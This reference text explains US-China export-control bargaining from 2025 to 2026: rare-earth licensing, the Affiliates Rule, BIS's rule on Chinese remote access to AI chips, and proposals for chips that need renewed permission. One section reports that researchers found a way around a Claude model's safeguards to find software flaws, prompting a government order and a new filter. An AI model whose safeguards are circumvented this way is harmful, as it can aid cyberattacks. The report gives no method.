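The two governments had agreed a tariff truce in Geneva that month, and American officials expected it to restore rare earth supplies. China stayed in the agreement but delayed the licences, and American factories began to shut down, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. The United States then imposed its own export curbs. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said these were meant to show China that America could "annoy you back", according to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*. In London in June, China promised faster licence reviews and the United States agreed to lift its recent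 curbs, according to CSIS's *London Calling*.

### Two expansions in ten days

The next round began on 29 September 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a listing on the Entity List had covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS worried that listed companies were setting up new firms to buy what they could not buy themselves. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies.

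The test adds up the shares of different listed owners, so two that hold 25 percent each are enough. It also applies through a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, then C falls under the rule because B does, even though the listed company's indirect stake in C is only 25 percent. BIS can penalise a seller that violates the rule even if the seller did not know who owned its customer.

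The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump and Xi Turn Back the Clock* (2025) says the rule would have restricted exports to thousands of subsidiaries, but BIS estimated that a year without it would mean only 245 fewer licence applications. The two figures are compatible, because many sellers would probably drop a doubtful customer instead of applying for a licence. If so, the number of applications is a poor guide to how much trade the rule would stop.

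On 9 October China announced six sets of new controls, covering five more rare earths, equipment and technology for processing rare earths, battery materials and industrial diamonds. The law firm Pillsbury (2025) thought the controls might be a response to the Affiliates Rule.

The most ambitious of the six, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would have needed China's permission to export certain products to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. China would also have refused, in principle, to license sales to blacklisted companies and to subsidiaries in which they held at least 50 percent, a test close to the American one.

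Some of the controls were aimed at the chip industry. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*, officials would review applications case by case if the materials were for making advanced chips or for some uses in AI. It is unclear how well China could have enforced the rule on foreign goods because, as Sanderson notes, it is hard to tell which products contain Chinese rare earths.

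### What the Busan truce suspended

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China agreed to do the same with its October controls. The truce also included lower American tariffs, Chinese purchases of soybeans and a pause in higher port fees. A few days later China suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 after an earlier round of American chip controls.

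| Measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October controls on rare earths and other goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities | April 2025 | Suspended until about 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
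| China's licensing of seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the US military | December 2024 | In force |

Much of what the two governments gave up was new or not yet in force. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), the 0.1 percent test for foreign goods was due to begin on 1 December 2025, and China suspended it on 7 November. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks, and a temporary licence had eased it for some transactions. But China kept the April licensing, which had already closed factories.

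The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that China had won tariff relief and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule "without giving up anything meaningful in return". This slightly overstates the case, since China also promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of soybeans a year, but it fairly describes the export controls. China created a new threat in October and traded it away in November, which left its position on rare earths the same as in September.

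The two governments also described the deal differently. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, to benefit American users and their suppliers around the world. Pillsbury found no mention of general licences in the Chinese announcements that followed. The leaders issued no joint statement, so each side could later accuse the other of breaking commitments the other had never published.

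The United States used a security measure as a bargaining chip in the truce. BIS had argued in September that national security required the Affiliates Rule or something stricter. A month later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced in a television interview that the government would suspend the rule, as ArentFox Schiff (2025) noted. Such trades may make it harder to persuade companies and allies that the next rule is really about security.

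### How the stay works

BIS put the American half of the bargain into effect through its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The stay works as follows:

1. On 10 November 2025 BIS took the Affiliates Rule's provisions out of the working regulations, but it did not repeal the rule.
2. In the same notice, it published instructions for putting each provision back on 10 November 2026.
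3. If BIS did nothing more, those instructions would take effect and the licence requirements would return.
4. To prevent this, BIS had to publish another notice in time. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so in November 2026, moving the end of the stay to 10 January 2027.

Treasury Secretary Bessent had announced the extension on 24 September 2026, the week Trump and Xi met in Washington. He said the rule would stay suspended, but for the next six weeks the regulations still provided for its return in November. A legal briefing on Mondaq (2026) advised companies to keep preparing for its return.

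A stayed control returns unless officials act to extend the stay, so a dispute inside the government or an oversight can let it return. This makes the threat to restore it more believable than a threat to tighten controls in the usual way, which requires officials to make and defend a new decision that an internal dispute can delay.

A short extension does less to strengthen the promise. Suppose the Chinese side gains 1 a month from trade with its affiliates and would lose 3 by making a concession. A one-year stay is worth 12, far more than the concession. A two-month extension is worth only 2, so conceding makes sense only if the Chinese government expects further extensions.

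While the stay lasts, American companies can sell to affiliates of listed companies without the licence that the Affiliates Rule would require. They still need a licence for advanced AI chips and other goods that BIS controls whether or not the buyer is listed. The affiliates have had 14 months to buy as much as they like of everything else the rule would have covered, and BIS cannot take those goods back when the stay ends in January. They therefore have a reason to stockpile before then.

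China's suspensions also have end dates, but they carry less of this risk for China. Foreign buyers still need a licence under the April controls for each of the seven rare earths, so Chinese officials can keep buyers from stockpiling during the truce.

### Keeping foreign stocks low

A car maker uses up its stock of magnets as it builds cars, much as Huawei used up its stock of processors by selling phones. How long a factory can keep building cars after its supply is cut off therefore depends on its reserve. Press reports from the summer of 2025 describe three ways in which China kept these reserves small.

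In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that China was limiting rare-earth export licences for American manufacturers to six months, citing people familiar with the matter. Mint reprinted the story as *China Puts Six-Month Limit on Its Ease of Rare-Earth Export Licenses* (Wei, Schwartz and Bade, 2025). A Reuters source gave the same figure, according to Capital Brief's *US-China deal doesn't tackle some rare earths restrictions*. The April announcement does not mention a six-month limit, so the evidence is two matching accounts from anonymous sources at the time of the London talks.

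The quantity a licence allows matters more than its duration for keeping stocks low, because a buyer could import several years' supply before a short licence expired. For example, a factory might use 10 tonnes of magnets a month and hold 20 tonnes in reserve. If each six-month licence allows 60 tonnes, the reserve never grows, and officials can always stop the factory within about two months by cutting off its supply. If the licence allows 90 tonnes, the reserve reaches 50 tonnes by the time it expires, enough for five months. The six-month limit does give officials a regular opportunity to reconsider, and renewing the 60-tonne licence a month late would halve the factory's reserve.

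To set the quantity this precisely, officials need to know how much each factory uses. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the Chinese ministry was asking applicants for production details and confidential customer lists. This is the best documented of the three practices, because the report, copied in Vietnam Agriculture (2025), cites both companies and official guidelines. LatestLY's *China Demands Sensitive Business Data for Rare Earth Exports* reports that one applicant, Andrea Pratesi, said his company had sent photographs and a video of its production line, the names of its customers and some of their orders.

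Such questions are not unusual in export control, and the American and Japanese governments have asked similar ones. But the answers also show Chinese officials where a shortage would hurt most. Bloomberg's *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage* (2025) reported that the German government knew less than China did about German companies' supply chains.

Third, China discouraged stockpiling directly. In August 2025, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that China was warning foreign companies not to build up large inventories, and one of them said officials were deliberately limiting the volumes they approved. The newspaper's *China cracks down on foreign companies stockpiling rare earths* also cites a survey by the US-China Business Council, whose members had noticed that unusually large orders attracted more scrutiny. Half of the companies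 surveyed said China had rejected most of their applications or left them pending.

Some of the delay may simply have been administrative. China had just introduced a worldwide licence requirement, and officials were reviewing a backlog of thousands of applications line by line. Slow processing would also have kept stocks low, but it is harder to explain the scrutiny of large orders as an administrative delay, and that scrutiny fits what the two anonymous sources said.

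China was better placed to limit its buyers' reserves than the US Congress had been to limit India's reserves of reactor fuel. It could apply its limit to each shipment, and its buyers mostly had no other supplier. It also gave them no grace period like the one in which Huawei stocked up on memory chips.

Some companies responded by moving work to China. Regal Rexnord, an American motor maker, began assembling some products there because finished products are easier to export than the magnets inside them. This suits China's industrial policy, but a later cut-off of magnets would also harm such companies less.

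### Promised and actual shipments

China's magnet exports began to recover after the London deal. In June 2025 it exported 3,188 tonnes worldwide, more than twice as much as in May but 38 percent less than a year earlier. Sanderson found that the April controls made little difference to China's magnet exports for 2025 as a whole, but exports of heavy rare-earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. Foreign companies could therefore still buy Chinese magnets, but had more difficulty obtaining the materials to make their own.

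The Busan truce was supposed to guarantee American buyers an uninterrupted supply of rare earths. In August 2026 China sent the United States 512 tonnes of magnets, according to a Financial Times report summarised in MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). That was 11 times the May 2025 low, but 13 percent less than in August 2025, before the truce, and 20 percent less than in July 2026. American officials believed China had not fully kept its promise, and the consultancy Capital Economics thought China was slowing licences to test the limits of the truce.

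The August figures alone do not prove this. Exports to Germany fell by 22 percent over the same year, more than those to the United States, and China had no comparable quarrel with Germany. The first half of 2026 is more suggestive. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China held back shipments to the United States and Japan in those months, while its magnet exports overall reached a new high.

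Less-processed rare earths have become scarcer and more expensive. The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026) gives Chinese customs data for ores, metals and compounds. From January to October 2026, export value rose by 46.4 percent while volume fell by 8.7 percent, so the average price per tonne rose by about 60 percent, although a change in the mix of elements could explain part of the increase.

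China also used its licences in disputes that the truce did not cover. In January 2026 it restricted dual-use exports to Japan after the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about Taiwan. In October it said it would keep approving rare-earth licences for Europe whether or not the truce with the US continued, according to *Glädjebesked för EU* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report of a CNBC story. China can thus use the same April rule to treat each foreign government differently, without publishing a new one.

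The truce also did not stop China from adding American companies to its own blacklist. On 22 June 2026, five weeks after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, China barred dual-use exports to ten American companies (Sadden, 2026). They included MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth, which makes magnets. The Group of Seven countries had just agreed to limit their imports of rare earths and magnets from any one country outside the group to less than 60 percent by 2030. China's choice of companies suggests that it wanted to slow competitors that could make its licences less important.

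### A test in November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the truce seemed secure. BIS's extension took effect, and China extended the pause on its October controls to 10 January, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China also kept its ban on exports to 16 American entities suspended. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) notes that exporters must still apply for a licence for each sale to these entities.

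A week later the United States published its rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule went against the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

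China could have retaliated simply by letting its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on 27 November. The ban would have hurt, since China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Instead, The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported that the ministry extended the pause on 24 November to 27 January. On the same day as the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing aircraft.

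Analysts have offered several explanations, many of them in a Bloomberg article that the Hindustan Times carried as *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. One is that Xi was relying on his relationship with Trump. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said American agencies had "different practices" and China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. In this view, China blamed the chip rule on the Commerce Department and expected the President to moderate it.

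Another explanation is that China was responding to Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang as chief executive the day before, after lobbying by Trump. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Huang's return "a huge victory" for China. But Wilder thought China had probably planned the extension beforehand and at most chose the day to send Trump a message. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University rejected the idea that the extension was a reward. He said China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce and could still escalate if the next American chip rule went further.

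Chinese politics may also have mattered. Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials, so he has reasons to want a year of calm relations with the United States.

China most likely extended its pause on the minerals export ban to keep it in line with the truce, which the two governments had agreed in September to extend to January. The pause would otherwise have run out before then. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noted that the extension lasted only two months and roughly matched the end of the tariff deal. Letting the pause lapse would have broken with that arrangement and given the United States a reason to bring back the Affiliates Rule. China gave up little by extending the pause, because it could threaten the same ban again in January.

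A year earlier, China had responded to the Affiliates Rule with six new sets of controls in ten days. The Council on Foreign Relations expected China to conclude from that success that it should retaliate even harder next time. It also expected Trump to hesitate before reopening the trade war. Neither prediction held in November 2026, when the United States imposed a major chip rule during the truce and China responded only with a warning.

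Both governments had more to lose in November 2026 than in September 2025, when the Affiliates Rule was already in force and China had to create something to trade for it. By November 2026, each had suspended a rule that the other wanted to keep suspended. China also had reason not to use its mineral controls too often. Sanderson finds that the controls of 2025 and 2026 have sped up the search for other suppliers, although analysts expect that search to take years.

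The restraint has not settled the dispute. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on Chinese goods, and China again reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi are expected to meet in Miami in December. Unless their governments agree on another extension, the Affiliates Rule and China's October controls are due to return on 10 January, 17 days before the minerals pause ends.

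## Rented computing power and chips that need renewed permission

In November 2026, China responded with only a warning to the American rule on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia. The owner of a data centre can cut off its customers, but the United States has no known way to switch off an H20 already running in China. Some researchers want chips designed to stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run, which would give suppliers similar control over chips they have sold.

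### The case for renting

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) appeared days after Trump announced that the government would take a share of Nvidia's H20 revenue. It argued that chips sold to China cannot be recovered and end up with unknown users. American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could instead buy the chips and rent out their computing power. They could check their Chinese customers' identities and military links, and end access if relations worsened. Nvidia would still make its sale, and the cloud companies would earn rent.

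Conditional licensing appeals to suppliers mainly because of how much the customer would lose in a cut-off. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips and adds 200 a month. If it owns them, six months without deliveries leaves it with 10,000 chips instead of 11,200, whereas if it rents them, a cut-off leaves it with none. In the inequality from the first section, V covers everything the company rents, so the supplier can ask for a larger concession in return for continued access.

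A cloud provider also knows at least how many chips its customers rent and who pays. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that providers could monitor what customers run on the chips, although they generally say they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy. American law also lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad.

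Tan points out that unrestricted renting weakens the US government's control over chip sales. A Chinese company that can rent Nvidia's newest chips in Indonesia has less need for a licence to buy the older H200. Controls on renting would therefore make chip licences more valuable to China, and threatening such controls could be useful in negotiations even if the United States never imposed them.

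### Foreign providers, copied models and domestic chips

RAND assumed in its proposal that American companies would keep the chips, but many Chinese companies rent from providers in other countries. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Chinese companies probably prefer to rent outside the United States because the US can gather intelligence more easily within its own borders.

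The American government has to use its export rules to make a Malaysian or Japanese company disconnect a customer, and the host country may object to losing business because of a quarrel between two other governments. Waiting for rental contracts to be renewed would also give the American government fewer chances to negotiate than selling the chips. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years, whereas companies replace chips they own every three to four years. RAND contrasted renting with ownership because it saw every renewal as a chance to negotiate, but its argument suggests shorter contracts than these.

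Ending access also does not take back the AI models that a customer has already trained. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, which the customer can copy to its own computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which the customer could download in less than 15 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The customer would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it needed for training. Renting therefore gives a supplier more power over future training than over existing models, and almost no power over models whose developers have published the weights.

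Fear of a cut-off may also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Tan reports the argument that the United States can cut off access only once, because doing so would speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. That may overstate the problem, since a provider can restore remote access in minutes without manufacturing or shipping anything, but a customer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not want to return.

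Chinese-made chips are still scarce, but consultant Paul Triolo says this could change in 2027 (quoted in Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). DeepSeek is already training its next main model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people cited in *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (Hindustan Times).

### What the November 2026 rule covers

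In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for" a company headquartered in China. It did not say whether this included chips that a Chinese company would only rent. It had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because nothing went to the customer. Companies therefore built data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere and rented capacity to Chinese customers.

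BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out how many chips it takes to cross the threshold:

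| Chip | Approximate TPP of each chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is a small amount of computing power by the standards of AI development. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. If INF Tech's Blackwell chips were also B200s, it was using about seven times the threshold.

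The limit applies to the computing power that covered companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. A centre with 20,000 H200s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without exceeding the limit. But if three Chinese companies rented 300 each, their combined 900 would exceed it.

BIS also adds up access across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are connected only digitally. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

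When a data centre buys chips, BIS now expects the seller to obtain the data centre's own checks on who its customers are, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

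The rule also applies to changes of use after delivery. Suppose a Thai data centre imported H200s to serve local banks and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats that change as a new transfer, which needs a licence even though the chips stay in the same racks. The requirement binds whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, whereas an ordinary export licence controls later use only through conditions on the original buyer.

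### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to keep doing so. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that BIS confirmed in guidance on 1 December that some operators need permission by 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. It also warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need from customers.

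An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to a company that wants to keep buying American chips, though BIS might still try to penalise an operator with no plans to expand. BIS's power over chips already installed abroad therefore depends partly on its control of new deliveries.

The legal authority for the ban is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition the licences for current services would lift. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it once thought it needed new legislation. It now argues that part of the ban already existed, because the 2023 rule covered any data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than 50 percent of the computing power. BIS says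 companies that broke that rule should report themselves.

Nvidia may have anticipated this reading. Before the new rule, it had reportedly told data-centre customers to provide no more than 49 percent of their capacity to Chinese companies (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). A data centre that followed this advice would pass the 50 percent test but could still far exceed the new threshold.

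BIS will consider applications case by case, so it could in principle approve more of them when relations with China are good. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more applications a year, few enough for officials to weigh the diplomatic effect of each. But BIS has given no criteria for these decisions, so the Chinese government cannot know what it would have to do to secure an approval, as with the H200.

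The rule has two notable gaps. First, a data centre can serve Chinese companies above the threshold if they use the chips only for recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show people, and the exporter reports this to BIS. Second, the rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent computing power there, where American agencies can most easily watch them and shut them out. This second gap is close to RAND's proposal, but it may not last, since ChinaTalk expects BIS to address it.

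To prevent smuggling, BIS now also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

### Cancelled contracts and China's rented share

Within days of the announcement, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent B300 chips in Indonesia from 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), citing The Information, says the company had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, compared with the usual 15 percent, which suggests it was eager to secure the chips. Moonshot has also suspended talks on other deals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips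 to Chinese firms*.

Hindustan Times reports that bankers are also reconsidering whether to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company that planned to serve ByteDance. The rule can therefore reduce the supply of rented chips before BIS has refused any licences. This would be hard to reverse quickly, because banks that have just seen the rules change will want to know how long an approval will last.

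ChinaTalk put rented chips at more than a third of all China's computing power in April 2026, but a newer model lowered its estimate to about a fifth for November. Rented chips matter more for the most advanced work because they tend to be in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power China can use to train its best models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

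Before the rule, the think tank IFP forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad and get another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to NDTV Profit. This is broadly in line with ChinaTalk's estimate for advanced work, but IFP's figure is for a later date and the two may define advanced computing differently.

If ChinaTalk's November figures are right, ending all foreign renting would immediately remove about a fifth of China's computing power. Chinese companies could not easily keep this capacity by renting below the threshold. They would have to spread 1.2 million H100s across nearly 1,600 unlinked data centres, each with about 757 H100s, which is too few to train a leading model.

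There are already signs of delay. Lin notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could push this into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule may not have caused all of the delay, because existing services still had their 90 days and American companies were also disrupting Chinese developers' attempts to train models on the outputs of American ones. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power.

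Some Chinese companies are exploring ways around the rule by using American and European data centres through local firms without obvious links to China, according to industry insiders in a story carried by Hindustan Times. The insiders thought that this would be risky and that large enough clusters would be hard to find. ChinaTalk thinks the rule could be worth about six months of American lead in AI, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

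### The order on Mythos and Fable

Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had shown how quickly it could stop access to a service. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for selected partners working on cyberdefence.

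On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, according to a copy described in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export".

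The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening.

Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws. There were also reports of concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that these reports came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

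Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter granting this permission. It solved part of the nationality problem, because Anthropic could check the organisation instead of each user. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to other partners.

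By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick said he could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

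The government cut off access within hours and restored it 18 days later. That was much faster than most of the reversals in the earlier cases, partly because the models had stayed on servers Anthropic could control. But this was not conditional licensing as this reference uses the term, because the government obtained commitments from an American company rather than a foreign government, and it had no dispute with most of the countries that lost access.

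Those countries still noticed how much they depended on an American decision. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the power to end access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. It is also unsettled whether using a model on an American server counts as an export, because, as Reddie points out, the model itself never leaves the country.

### Chips that need renewed permission

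A chip could give its supplier similar control even after the buyer had taken it home. In a 2024 paper for RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues discussed one approach, called offline licensing, in which a chip works only for a limited time or number of calculations unless it receives a new permission. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a public key, a number that the chip can use to check a digital signature.
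2. As the chip runs, it counts down from a fixed allowance of hours or calculations.
3. Before the allowance runs out, the chip produces a request containing its identity and a new random number. The owner sends this to the licensing authority.
4. If the authority agrees, it signs a permission for that request with a secret key that only it holds.
5. The chip checks the signature and the random number, then resets its allowance. Without a valid permission, it slows down or stops.

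The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old permission. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the request and the permission on a memory stick.

Such a chip would be durable, but its permission would be consumable. If an authority stops issuing permissions that last T days, and the chips' renewal dates are evenly spread, the share still running after t days is

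1 − t/T

If permissions lasted 90 days and the supplier stopped renewing them, a country that owned 300,000 such chips would lose the use of about 100,000 in each of the next three months. The supplier would not have to recover the chips, whereas the United States has the right to demand nuclear material back from India but relies on India to hand it over.

As with India's fuel reserve, the length of the permission determines how long the owner can hold out. A one-week permission puts pressure on the owner almost at once, but a fault at the licensing office could stop thousands of chips even when relations are good. The authority would also have to avoid issuing permissions far in advance, because owners could stockpile them.

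### Location checks and the two bills

A location check is a simpler tool. A chip exchanges signed messages with servers in known places, and the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Reply times from several servers can give a rough location.

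Checking a chip's location can help show that someone has smuggled it from Malaysia to China. It does not stop the chip from running, and it is of little use when a Chinese company has bought an H200 legally and keeps it where it promised. An authority could combine the two tools by checking a chip's location before renewing its permission, but only the renewal requirement would let the authority respond to a diplomatic quarrel.

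Some of the technology needed for chips that require renewed permission already exists. Modern AI chips check the maker's signature on their basic software, and recent Nvidia chips can prove their identity with a secret key. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could help data-centre operators locate their chips. But no chipmaker is known to sell AI chips that need a government's regular permission to keep running. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

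The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be fitted, before export, with a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The bill would also order a study of further security features, but it would not require chips to have renewable permissions. It has not become law.

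The Remote Access Security Act would address renting by extending export controls to remote access, including access to data centres in the United States. It would also let BIS punish providers that break the rules. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Tan reports that the House had passed a revised version by May 2026, and WilmerHale confirmed in November that it was still not law. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

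The November rule has made the Remote Access Security Act less urgent, but the Act would still give BIS's authority over foreign data centres a firmer legal basis. It would also cover data centres in the United States, where BIS has little power because installing a chip there is not an export.

### Would anyone buy such chips?

A renewable permission would require more trust from the buyer than an ordinary licence does, because the buyer could lose the use of every chip it had paid for. That possible loss raises V, but a buyer that doubted it would get renewal even after making a concession would have good reason not to buy the chips, or to ask for a large discount.

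The buyer might also suspect that the chip did more than count hours. A request for permission would not have to reveal anything about the buyer's work, because it could contain only an identity and a random number. But the buyer would have to trust the maker's claim that the chip had no hidden functions, or find a way to inspect it.

Both the licensing authority and the chips themselves could be attacked. Anyone who stole the authority's secret key could issue permissions to every chip that accepted that key. An attacker who shut down the licensing office could eventually stop chips that hospitals and banks relied on. A chip's owner has physical access to it and plenty of time to try resetting the counter or loading an older version of the software. A method that worked on one chip might work on every chip of the same design. A company that rents computing power from a data centre can't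 try these attacks because it never holds the chip.

A supplier also could not easily add the feature to chips already in China. Even if new software could make an existing chip require renewed permission, the owner could refuse to install it. The requirement would therefore apply mainly to future sales, and hundreds of thousands of older chips would keep running without it.

The Chinese government objected to the H20 because it suspected a backdoor, and it would probably object more strongly to a chip whose maker advertised one. Chips that need renewed permission might be easier to sell to data centres in countries with no comparable alternative to Nvidia, but some of those countries' governments have also been looking for an alternative since the Anthropic order.

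## What a cut-off does to chips, oil, reactor fuel and industrial materials

Chips already delivered keep working after a cut-off, but supplies of oil and process chemicals run out. A few formulas show how soon a cut-off would affect each kind of buyer and when stocking up beforehand is worthwhile.

### How long a reserve lasts

Suppose a buyer holds a reserve R, uses U a month and can get S a month from home production and other suppliers. After a cut-off, the reserve lasts

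T = R / (U − S) months

If S is as large as U, the reserve never runs out. By this formula, Japan's oil reserve in July 1941 would have lasted about 13 months.

Replacement supply can matter more than the size of the reserve. A six-month reserve lasts six months if the buyer has no other supply, a year if it can replace half of what it uses, and five years if it can replace 90 percent. By late 1980 the Soviet Union had replaced nearly all the missing American grain with grain from other sellers, so it hardly needed a reserve.

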